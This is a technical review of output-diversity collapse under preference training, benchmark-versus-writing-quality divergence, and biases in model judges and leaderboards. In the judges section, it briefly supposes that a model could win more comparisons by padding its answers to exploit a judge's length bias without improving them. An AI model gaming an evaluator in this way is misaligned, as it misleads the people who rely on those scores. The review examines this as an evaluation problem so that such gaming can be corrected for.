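At a low β, swapping the direction of the KL greatly changes the ratio. This gives some support to *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), which argues that researchers have overlooked other divergences as a way to preserve variety. But 10 to 1 is still a concentrated distribution, and the swapped penalty also leaves the ratio between equally rewarded responses unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that β, the rewards and the reference probabilities matter more than the direction of the KL.

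*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising average reward pushes the model towards a single outcome. The KL penalty only opposes that push, so developers have to tune its strength. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) less accurately claims that the penalty prevents collapse because every response the reference model can produce keeps some probability. The premise is correct, but at β = 0.01 the worse response in the table would appear about once in 5 × 10²¹ draws.

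In practice, training can narrow a model's outputs even more than the optimum would. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The optimum would have kept the model's original ratio of 1s to 2s. Instead, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favoured before training. Chance probably plays a part, because an answer that happens to come up more often in the samples gets more reinforcement. The KL penalty opposes this only weakly at the β values used (0.001 to 0.03).

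*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a further loss of variety when the network can only approximate the ideal distribution. Suppose a narrow model answers correctly 99% of the time at a KL of 5 from the reference, and a more varied model answers correctly 95% of the time at a KL of 1. With a penalty of β times the KL, the objective favours the varied model if β is above 0.01 and the narrow model if it is below.

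### Variety of words, meanings and repeated choices

The simplest measure of word variety divides the number of distinct words or short phrases by the total number. It penalises long texts, which inevitably reuse words. If we drew words at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, about 99.5% of the words in a 100-word text would be distinct, but only 63% in a 10,000-word text. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for length by dividing by the number of distinct phrases that random draws would give:

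EAD = N / ( V · [ 1 − (1 − 1/V)^C ] )

N is the number of distinct phrases, C is the total number of phrases, and V is the size of the vocabulary. In the example, EAD is 1 at both lengths. Real writing uses some words far more than others, so the correction is only approximate.

Researchers measure how much responses to one prompt vary in meaning by sampling several, converting each into an embedding, and subtracting the average cosine similarity between pairs from 1. The Vendi score uses the same similarities to calculate an effective number of different responses. For example, sixteen responses score 2 if they form two unrelated groups of eight identical responses. Both measures count errors as variety, so a model that gives many different wrong answers scores higher than one that is always right.

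A model can also repeat a choice across prompts, for example by naming the heroine Elara in stories with different plots. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measure this as the probability that two characters, drawn at random from all of a model's stories, share a name:

collision probability = Σ c_i·(c_i − 1) / ( N·(N − 1) )

Here c_i is the number of characters with name i, and N is the number of characters. If 20 of 100 characters are named Elara and no other name repeats, the collision probability is 3.8%. It counts only exact matches, so alternating between "Kaelen Voss" and "Kaelen Thorne" can lower it.

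### Which training removes variety

Kirk and colleagues published much-cited early evidence in 2023. Skobelev and colleagues report that in this study, RLHF made summaries less varied, both for the same prompt and across different prompts, but made no meaningful difference on instruction following.

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared five methods on models that learned to summarise Reddit posts and then had to summarise news articles, a change of inputs that the title calls "domain shift". The methods were DPO, KTO and ORPO, which learn from a fixed dataset, and PPO and GRPO, which use reinforcement learning. To measure variety, the researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.

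After training on Reddit data alone, the supervised model kept the most variety of meaning. DPO scored 0.23 on the embedding measure and ORPO 0.32, while PPO and GRPO scored about 0.10 higher. Changing the data had a larger effect. In another set of runs, the chosen responses were news summaries by a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the rejected ones were the news dataset's original summaries. DPO's win rate against those originals rose from 58% to 79%. But variety of meaning fell to 0.06–0.07 for the methods that learn from a fixed dataset, and EAD fell from about 0.86 to 0.51, probably because the models had learned Llama's template for a summary.

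*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by the same researchers, traced the loss stage by stage. It sampled 16 responses per prompt from 13 versions of the 7B Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks. The table shows changes in how varied the responses were in meaning, as percentages of the base model's score.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
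|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed little variety from Think partly because supervised fine-tuning on the output of two teacher models had already removed most of it. That can't be the whole explanation, since DPO also removed a smaller share of the variety that remained, about a tenth in Think compared with more than a third in Instruct. The two versions were trained on different preference pairs, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the starting point and how much from the pairs.

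The RL-Zero runs kept 93% of the base model's variety, even though they had no KL penalty, which should make the optimum extremely narrow. They were probably still far from that optimum. Their accuracy on GSM8K was 50–61%, compared with 93% for Think, and a judge model rated their stories no better than the base model's. GX-Chen and colleagues' formula describes the result of training to completion, so a model whose training stops earlier can still produce varied output.

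Word variety and variety of meaning can change in opposite directions. On story prompts, Think scored 0.80 on EAD, which measures word variety, up from 0.23 for the base model. Its embedding score, which measures variety of meaning, was 0.20, down from 0.54. Word variety alone would have been a misleading measure of how varied the stories were. The judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so the loss of variety in meaning came with a large gain in quality.

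### Models that are too varied

A model may start with too much variety, so losing some isn't always a fault. Skobelev and colleagues compare models with the people they are supposed to represent. They divide the probability that two of a model's responses to the same prompt match by the probability that two people's responses match. If people choose four answers equally often, two people agree 25% of the time. A model that gives the four answers 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time gives matching answers 52% of the time, so its ratio is 2.1. A ratio below 1 means that the model is more varied than people are.

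A ratio of 1 means that a model's answers are exactly as concentrated as people's. In a test of four instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, three had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on survey questions. On programming problems, where a similarity score replaced exact matches, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so the answers were sometimes too concentrated and sometimes not concentrated enough. Supervised fine-tuning on human responses moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides, but this doesn't show that more preference pairs would have the same effect. A model with a ratio of 1 can also still favour a different answer from the one people favour.

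Skobelev and colleagues also prove that for any two distributions p and q,

| C(p) − C(q) | ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

where C is the probability that two samples match, or their average similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. To prove this, they draw a pair of independent samples from each distribution. The KL between the pairs is 2·KL(p ‖ q), and Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL. The factors of 2 cancel, and C can't change by more than the total variation between the pairs.

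Limiting the shift therefore also limits how much variety the model can lose. If the KL between the tuned model and the reference model is 0.01 for a whole response, the probability that two responses match can change by at most 0.1. At a KL of 1 or more, the bound is uninformative because no probability can change by more than 1. Preference training often exceeds a KL of 1.

### Suppressing a favourite name

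Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested whether suppressing a model's favourite names merely promotes others. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, then split the collision probability between old favourites (names given to at least 2% of a model's characters at the start) and all other names. The averages below exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely named its characters.

| Method | Old favourites | Other names | Total |
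|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| A list of 20 banned names in the prompt | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| A reviewer model that checks for overused names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| A program that rejects names already used too often | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

New favourites appeared under the ban, such as Hemlock, which Gemma 3 27B gave to 44 characters. On average, collisions among old favourites fell by 6.8 percentage points and collisions among other names rose by 1.1, so the rise cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. These averages don't support the claim by Mozo Quesada and colleagues that the new names concentrate just as heavily as the old ones.

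Banning a model's favourite name can make its choices less varied if the runner-up is almost as common. Suppose a model picks Elara 40% of the time, Elias 35%, and each of 25 other names 1%. The probability that two independently named characters share a name is 28.5%. If a ban on Elara leaves the relative odds of the other names unchanged, Elias rises to 58% and the probability of a shared name rises to 34.7%. If Elias had started at 20%, with 40 other names at 1% each, the same ban would have lowered that probability from 20.4% to 12.2%.

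The ban also made names less realistic. In English stories, the share of characters with a first name from the US register fell from 52% to 20%, and the corresponding share in German stories fell from 43% to 9%. When given the list, Llama 3.3 70B named far more characters and called 78 of them Zorvath.

One of the 20 models was a version of Gemma trained with FTPO. Under the ban, it used the name Fitzwilliam most often, giving it to 51 characters. This count doesn't show the effect of FTPO alone, because the prompt also contained the list of banned names.

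The most effective method had the model write each story with placeholder names and then suggest five sets of names. A program then rejected the overused ones. Suggesting several sets accounted for most of the gain, even without any record of earlier names. The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. In a small blind test, readers preferred the resulting names in 6 of the 8 comparisons that had a clear winner, but 8 comparisons are too few to rule out chance. More varied names didn't come with more varied plots. The stories became more alike when the prompt gave no list of objects to include, whatever names they used.

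### Remedies

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) chooses preference pairs by rarity as well as quality, so that rare but good responses serve as the chosen examples. GX-Chen and colleagues apply a similar idea to rewards in Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). For each response y whose reward is above a threshold, they replace the reward with

r(z) + β · log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

where z is a good response that the reference model is likely to give. In the formula for the optimum, π_ref(y) then cancels, so all the good responses become equally likely.

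The gains in diversity were mixed when GX-Chen and colleagues used MARA to train Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and tested it on creative questions. EAD rose from 0.41 to 0.54 or 0.57, depending on the direction of KL, compared with 0.50 for GRPO. But the embedding measure fell from 0.220 to 0.186 or 0.193, no better than GRPO's 0.193. The average number of functionally different answers rose from 4.0 to 4.1 or 4.6, with a standard error of about 0.25 on each figure. Both MARA and DivPO also depend on a judgment of which responses are good, and a reward model is likely to be least reliable on rare responses.

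An entropy bonus rewards the model directly for spreading out its probabilities. Adding α times the entropy to the usual objective changes the optimum to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^( β/(α+β) ) · exp( r(y)/(α+β) )

Sampling whole responses from the original optimum at a temperature of 1 + α/β gives the same distribution. With α and β both at 0.1, the temperature is 2, and the ratio of 148 to 1 falls to 12 to 1.

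Both methods make bad responses more likely along with good ones. Suppose the reference model gives the two responses a probability of 45% each and a third, faulty response 10%. The faulty response's reward is 0.5 below the lower of the other two rewards. At β = 0.1, doubling the temperature makes the second-best response 11 times as likely and the faulty one nearly 300 times as likely. A quality floor addresses this by encouraging variety only among responses that meet a minimum standard.

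Samplers apply temperature to each token, so a higher temperature also makes stray characters and other rare faults more common in long texts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites earlier work that found temperature can't recover variety lost in training.

### When less variety is better

When a question has one right answer, most of the variety a model can lose consists of mistakes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* separates the loss of mistakes from the loss of varied correct responses by measuring variety again among correct responses only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong programs. For mathematics, 57–64% remained, and for instructions with checkable requirements, 83% remained. Karouzos and colleagues also count a fall in contradictions between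 summaries of the same article as an improvement, because those summaries shouldn't contradict each other.

Training for accuracy may benefit from less varied responses. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that penalising KL(tuned ‖ reference) worked better than penalising KL(reference ‖ tuned) on mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because the second penalty kept entropy higher than was useful.

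The loss of variety is harder to justify on questions where people legitimately disagree. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, Think's responses varied 78% less in meaning than the base model's. This measure relies on embeddings, so it can't show which viewpoints disappeared.

Variety among correct answers can also help when a model makes several attempts and a majority vote picks the final answer. Two Olmo versions each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. Voting over 16 attempts added 15 percentage points for the version with twice as much variety among its correct answers, and 7 points for the other. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most frequent answer was often a misconception.

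## Why writing quality and benchmark scores can diverge

When Paech and colleagues used DPO to stop gemma-3-12b from using 8,000 overused words and phrases, the model's score for long stories fell by nearly half, while its MMLU score fell by 3%. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice test uses very little of the output distribution. The probabilities of a few answers can decide each question, while writing a 30,000-token story means sampling from the distribution 30,000 times.

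### Three kinds of test

A likelihood-scored test gives a model a question and a fixed set of answers, and a program calculates the probability that the model assigns to each answer. The model doesn't write anything. For a question x and an answer y with tokens y_1 to y_n, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a multiple-choice mathematics test, uses the score

L(y|x) = Σ_j log p( y_j | x, y_1, …, y_(j−1) )

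The test scores each possible answer by adding up the log-probabilities the model gives its tokens, then dividing by the answer's length. Without the division, longer answers would tend to score lower, because log-probabilities are never positive. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

When the answers are single letters, L is one log-probability, and the softmax denominators cancel when two answers are compared, as they do in the DPO loss for a single token. With four options, the result depends only on the differences between four logits, even though the model might rarely sample any of those letters.

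Other tests, such as GSM8K, let the model write a short answer, from which a program extracts a letter or number to compare with the answer key. A low score can mean that the answers are wrong or just in the wrong format. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual knowledge test, requires the model to put its letter between two tags. Its designers chose generated answers partly because several commercial models don't reveal their log-probabilities. They acknowledge that the score may mix regional knowledge with skill at following instructions. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* scores open-weight models by likelihood and closed ones by the text they generate, so comparing the two groups also means comparing two kinds of test.

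Long writing has no answer key, so a person or another language model grades it. The grade can depend on any part of the text, including a name that appears too often or a paragraph that repeats an earlier one.

### How a shift can change one score and spare another

Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is B, and preference training teaches the model to start its replies with a friendly sentence instead of the answer's letter.

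| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| B (correct) | 60% | 0.6% |
| A | 20% | 0.2% |
| C | 8% | 0.08% |
| D | 2% | 0.02% |
| Anything else | 10% | 99.1% |

The total variation distance is large, at 0.89, but the model's answer on a likelihood-scored test is still B because the odds between the letters haven't changed. If a program accepts only replies that begin with an answer letter, the share of replies marked correct drops from 60% to 0.6%. A program that searches the whole reply for an answer might give the same score as before.

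A tiny shift can also change a likelihood score. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, B, a probability of 31% and a wrong answer, A, 30%. Swapping these probabilities gives a total variation of only 0.01, and sampled answers would be correct one percentage point less often. But a test that scores the most likely answer would now mark the question wrong. Over thousands of questions, such swaps largely cancel out unless training pushes the model towards wrong answers more often than right ones.

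Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found likelihood scores based on answers the model was extremely unlikely to give. They showed models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. The quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and the models often followed that instruction instead. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave "A" nearly all the probability and the five numbers a combined 5 × 10⁻¹². Rescaling the five probabilities to sum to 1 still produced a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts had an average AUC of 0.49, where random guessing would get 0.5. AUC is the chance that a case with a correct reader gets a higher forecast than one with an incorrect reader. When they began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about",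 the AUC rose to 0.62.

A score can be useful even when the answers it compares have a low combined probability. Guo and colleagues also tested a method that asks a model whether its own answer is true or false. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the words "True" and "False" together typically had less than one ten-millionth of the probability. Even so, their relative odds separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.86. A low total is therefore a reason to check a score against known answers before trusting or discarding it. This check matters after preference training because, as Qi and colleagues found, DPO shifts the opening tokens of a response most, and many likelihood tests score those tokens.

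The length of the output also matters. Suppose a shift has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing each token. It then changes about one single-letter answer in 1,000, up to 18% of 200-token solutions, and practically every 30,000-token story. Many of the changed solutions will still be marked correct, because the grader checks only the final number. A judge of the story reads the whole text, so faults that are rare per token can accumulate and are more likely to affect the grade.

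Scores on multiple-choice tests and tests with generated answers are often correlated. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, converted tests with generated answers into multiple-choice ones and tracked eight base models of up to 7 billion parameters through pretraining. The correlation between a model's scores in the two formats averaged 0.71 on GSM8K and about 0.87 on tests of factual knowledge, reading and programming. The correlation may be weaker between versions of one finished model, because their scores differ by only a few points, whereas scores change much more during pretraining.

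Hangya and colleagues also tried scoring the probability of the correct answer without comparing it with wrong answers. On TriviaQA, that score tended to fall as the model's written answers improved, with a correlation of −0.58. Similarly, DPO can lower the probability of a chosen response without harming the model's output.

There is some evidence that likelihood scores and written answers diverge after pretraining. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), the two formats ranked most models similarly on the same questions. The exceptions were the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, which did particularly well when they wrote their answers. Instruction tuning can include several training stages, so this doesn't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning.

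Multiple-choice scores may also depend partly on how well a model picks up clues in the answer options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models could often choose the correct answer on popular tests after seeing only the options. When models instead wrote their own answers and another model compared these with a reference answer, the rankings of several models changed significantly.

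### The gemma-3-12b comparison

Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b with DPO and FTPO on the same preference pairs, for ban lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 items. Word variety is given relative to the original model's, and suppression is how much less often banned phrases appear after training.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Long stories | Writing rubric | Word variety | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
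| Original | 0.590 | 0.888 | 51.3 | 67.8 | 100 | 0% |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 0.559 | 0.876 | 47.5 | 68.9 | 101 | 92% |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 0.565 | 0.880 | 49.4 | 67.3 | 98 | 90% |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 0.592 | 0.889 | 52.3 | 67.5 | 95 | 83% |
| DPO, 2,000 | 0.541 | 0.847 | 36.6 | 63.0 | 91 | 82% |
| DPO, 4,000 | 0.549 | 0.861 | 34.8 | 58.2 | 82 | 81% |
| DPO, 8,000 | 0.571 | 0.864 | 26.9 | 54.6 | 74 | 81% |

Among the three DPO models, MMLU scores rise as writing gets worse. A team choosing between them by MMLU would pick the one trained on 8,000 items, which has the lowest score on both writing tests. That model also scores higher on MMLU than the FTPO model trained on 2,000 items (0.571 against 0.559), although the FTPO model scores 14 points higher on the writing rubric, slightly above the original model.

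GSM8K was a better guide to writing quality, placing all three FTPO models above all three DPO models, as both writing tests do. This may be because solving a GSM8K problem takes more text than choosing a letter, so more of the damage shows. But six models are too few to establish that, and GSM8K ranks the three DPO models in the opposite order from the writing tests. Paech and colleagues describe GSM8K as generative but don't specify whether they scored MMLU by likelihood or from a generated answer.

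Some of the benchmark differences may be due to chance, and the paper's table gives no confidence intervals. If each run used all 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set and we treat the scores as independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two scores is about 2.5 points. The 2.4-point loss from DPO on 8,000 items is just within that margin. With MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the margin is about 1.2 points, so the 1.9-point loss is probably real, while the 1.2-point lead over FTPO on 2,000 items is borderline. All three DPO models scored below the original on both benchmarks, which makes some real loss more likely.

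DPO and FTPO are easiest to compare at 8,000 items, where they suppressed similar shares of the banned phrases (81% and 83%). FTPO scored 2.1 percentage points higher than DPO on MMLU and 2.5 higher on GSM8K, but 12.9 points higher on the writing rubric and 25.4 higher on long stories.

The tests differ in subject as well as in scoring. All the training pairs came from stories, so the update may have changed the model more on story prompts than on academic questions. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar difference after DPO on biographies. Grading long essays on academic subjects could help separate the explanations, as could checking whether the model still assigns higher likelihood to good continuations of a story than to bad ones.

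Story length probably contributed to the divergence. After DPO on 8,000 items, the model's score fell by 48% on the long stories but only 19% on the rubric test, which most likely used stories of about 1,000 words, like those in the training pipeline. The two tests had different judges and scales, so these percentages are only roughly comparable.

Language models rated the writing, not people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 graded the long stories, and OpenAI's GPT-5 applied the rubric. Five of the six rubric items concern problems with grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency and repetition, and the sixth is overall quality. The rubric is therefore better at detecting broken text than at predicting which of two competent stories a reader would enjoy more. The word-variety score doesn't depend on a judge because it combines several counts of distinct words and phrases. Less varied text isn't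 always worse, but a fall to 74% is consistent with the severe repetition, language errors and incoherence that Paech and colleagues describe.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the drop in rubric score after DPO. The text gives a range of 6–15 points, while the table lists drops of 4.8, 9.6 and 13.2 points for the three ban lists. These are 7%, 14% and 19% of the original model's score, so the 15% that the text highlights as its key result roughly matches only the middle list.

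The evidence here that DPO can ruin writing with little effect on benchmark scores comes from one model, gemma-3-12b, because the table has no DPO results for the others. It reports Mistral-Small and Llama-3.3-70B only with FTPO on 1,000 items, where both stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's scores on the two benchmarks and within 2.4 points on long stories.

### When fixing the text raises benchmark scores

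A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before giving a one-number answer, so its score on a mathematics test can depend on how well it generates long text. If the model gets stuck repeating itself, it may never reach the answer.

Liquid AI used FTPO to remove such loops, defined as passages repeated at least four times and covering at least 60 characters. The rejected token was the one that began the first repeat. The share of responses with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% for an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B and, under greedy decoding, from 22.9% to 1% for Qwen3.5-4B. Benchmark scores rose for both models. Liquid AI attributes its own model's improvement entirely to fewer loops, because the training pairs contained no new mathematics or code.

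We can check such an explanation by calculating the largest gain it could explain. If every looping response was wrong before training, and every response that no longer loops is now right, accuracy on those prompts would rise by 8.8 points for LFM2.5-2.6B and 21.9 points for Qwen3.5-4B. Any gain beyond that would need another cause. The actual gain from reduced looping should be smaller, since models tend to loop on problems they find hard.

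The size of the improvement also depended on temperature. Before training, the LFM model scored higher at higher temperatures because they reduced looping. After training, it did better with nearly greedy sampling and got worse at a temperature of 1. A comparison at only one temperature could therefore overstate or understate the effect of training.

This is a company's own report on its method, and the gains depended on stopping early, because longer training did harm.

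An individual developer, jiguack, reported similar results with Qwen3.5-9B on an unreviewed model page, *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*. On 153 mathematics problems that had supplied no training pairs, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, FTPO raised accuracy from 72.5% to 86.9% and reduced looping from 57.5% to 34.0%. The model gained 25 correct answers and lost 3. The page had earlier reported results on 100 problems, but 70 of them had supplied training pairs, and jiguack withdrew those figures.

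The replication also found faults that the accuracy scores did not reflect. In 18 of the 153 problems, the untrained model gave the correct answer and then kept rechecking it until it reached the token limit. The test counted these responses as correct. In another case, the scoring program turned the correct answer, "east", into an empty string. It marked the untrained model correct because that model had never finished its response and its answer was also empty, but it gave the trained models no credit for answering "East".

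Inference software can change a benchmark score without any change to the model's weights. After the untrained model finished reasoning, jiguack had the software insert "The final answer is", so the model only had to fill in a value. Accuracy on 49 competition problems rose from 55.1% to 71.4%.

### Judges and leaderboards

Users can notice bad writing that technical benchmarks don't measure. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "screwed up" the writing quality of GPT-5.2 (TechRadar, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘screwed up’ the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2*). He was responding to user feedback at a developer town hall and said OpenAI had prioritised coding and reasoning (Search Engine Journal, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*). That explanation doesn't identify a training stage, so the episode isn't evidence about preference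 fine-tuning.

Leaderboards collect such opinions systematically, but voters respond to presentation as well as content. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. They extended the Bradley-Terry model with terms for style:

P(A wins) = σ( s_A − s_B + Σ_f γ_f · Δ_f )

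Here s is a model's strength, Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in a feature f, such as length or bold text, and γ_f is the weight of that feature. With all the features included, an answer had 11% higher odds of winning for each standard deviation more bold text, and 16.8% higher odds for each standard deviation more varied vocabulary.

Between two evenly matched answers, 11% higher odds raise the chance of winning a vote only from 50% to 52.6%. But a model that always formats heavily gets this advantage in many of its comparisons. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks, and gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, dropped 48 places.

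Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted ranking with external benchmarks and found that it wasn't a better measure of ability than the unadjusted one. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, so adjusting for length can also remove the effect of real quality. They recommend publishing both rankings. Their vocabulary result also suggests that voters wouldn't reward every effect of an aggressive update, since DPO made gemma-3-12b's vocabulary less varied.

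Model judges can have much stronger preferences about style. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five of them pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one formatted with markdown (headings, lists and bold text). Other pairs compared an answer with an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the named version minus the share in which it preferred the other.

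| Judge | Markdown | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On 30 of the formatting pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. Thirty pairs give only a rough estimate of human preference, but the gap is large for most judges.

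Preference training could raise a model's win rate through these biases without improving its answers. If a judge has a length score of +0.40 and never declares a tie, it picks the longer version 70% of the time. A model that learned only to pad its answers would then beat its reference model in 70% of comparisons. This is one reason to correct win rates for length, as some of the DPO studies described earlier did.

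Claude Sonnet 4, which graded the long stories for Paech and colleagues, slightly preferred the shorter versions in Soumik's test. This result gives no reason to suspect that length inflated the story scores, although a judge may treat stories differently from answers to questions.

Longer answers also tend to get higher ratings in other settings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 higher. These comparisons held the question and judge constant, but the longer answers may have contained more useful information. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured a length bias in human raters (12.9%) as well as model judges (17.3%). A model can therefore learn to write at length from either human or model preference data.

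Very long texts may be harder to judge accurately. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong judges on six datasets, with texts sorted by length. Accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets but showed no steady decline on the other three. A judge's accuracy on short answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on 30,000-token stories, which needs to be measured separately.

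*Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* (Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira, 2025), a student project on Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, describes a case in which a reward model's judgments did not reflect a decline in benchmark accuracy. The reward model preferred the supervised version to the base model in 82% of comparisons, and the figure was the same after DPO on UltraFeedback. On a set of standard benchmarks, however, the supervised version beat 78% of the other models in the study on accuracy, and the DPO version only 56%. The evidence is weak, because the reward model compared just 50 examples and the benchmark figures rank only six models against each other. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the supervised version clearly higher than the DPO version, so the failure to detect the decline may be specific to that reward model.

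A leaderboard score can also rise because a developer tried many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a popular voting site, had let some companies test several models privately and publish only the best result. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points, a lead that means winning 64% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. Some of this advantage is luck, since the highest of ten noisy scores tends to overstate the quality of the model that got it. The same applies when a company trains many DPO models and reports the one its judge rated highest.

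### A procedure for measuring the trade-off

A team can measure how much writing quality or benchmark performance it gives up for a given improvement as follows.

1. **Train several versions.** Save several checkpoints for each method, including early ones, and repeat at least one run. Two of jiguack's runs with identical settings and the same random seed scored 66 and 72 on 100 problems, so a gap of that size between methods could come from training noise.

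2. **Compare methods at equal success.** Measure the target behaviour, such as phrase suppression, on prompts that training didn't use. If no two checkpoints match, interpolate. A method with a writing score of 66 at 70% suppression and 60 at 90% would score about 63 at 80%. Equal preference accuracy isn't enough, since DPO and FTPO both stopped at 85% and still differed by ten points in suppression on the 2,000-item list. The model should also still be able to use a suppressed phrase on request. Paech and colleagues tested this by asking for a 500-word story that contained the phrase exactly three times.

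3. **Fix the sampling settings.** Use the same prompts, temperature, truncation and token limit for every model. Test at the settings that users get, and again at temperature 1 without truncation, where changes to unlikely tokens have their full effect. For reasoning models, add a run at a low temperature, because that is where loops are most common.

4. **Score the same questions in more than one way.** With likelihood scoring, record the total probability of the permitted answers as well as the winner. With generated answers, count wrong, unreadable and unfinished responses separately, and read a sample of each. This can show whether the model has lost knowledge or only changed its format.

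5. **Test short and long outputs on the same subjects.** Ask for a paragraph, a page and a text as long as any that users will request. Count visible faults, such as repeated passages and stray characters, in each. Comparing lengths within a subject avoids confusing the effect of length with the effect of topic.

6. **Have people rate the writing.** Raters shouldn't know which model wrote which text, and the order should be random. If readers truly prefer one model 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting it. A model judge can cover many more texts. Run it twice with the texts in opposite orders and count a disagreement as a tie, as Soumik did in some tests. It also helps to repeat the comparison with the formatting removed and with texts of similar length.

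7. **Report paired confidence intervals.** Because both models answer the same questions, only the questions on which they differ affect the change in score. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 problems falls from 88% to 86%, with 40 answers newly wrong and 20 newly right. The paired 95% interval for the change runs from −3.5 to −0.5 points. If we wrongly treated the two scores as independent, it would run from −4.9 to +0.9, and the loss could pass for chance. For writing, resample whole prompts, since several stories or ratings from one prompt aren't independent. These intervals cover the choice of questions but not the differences between training runs, so the report should also list each repeated run's score.
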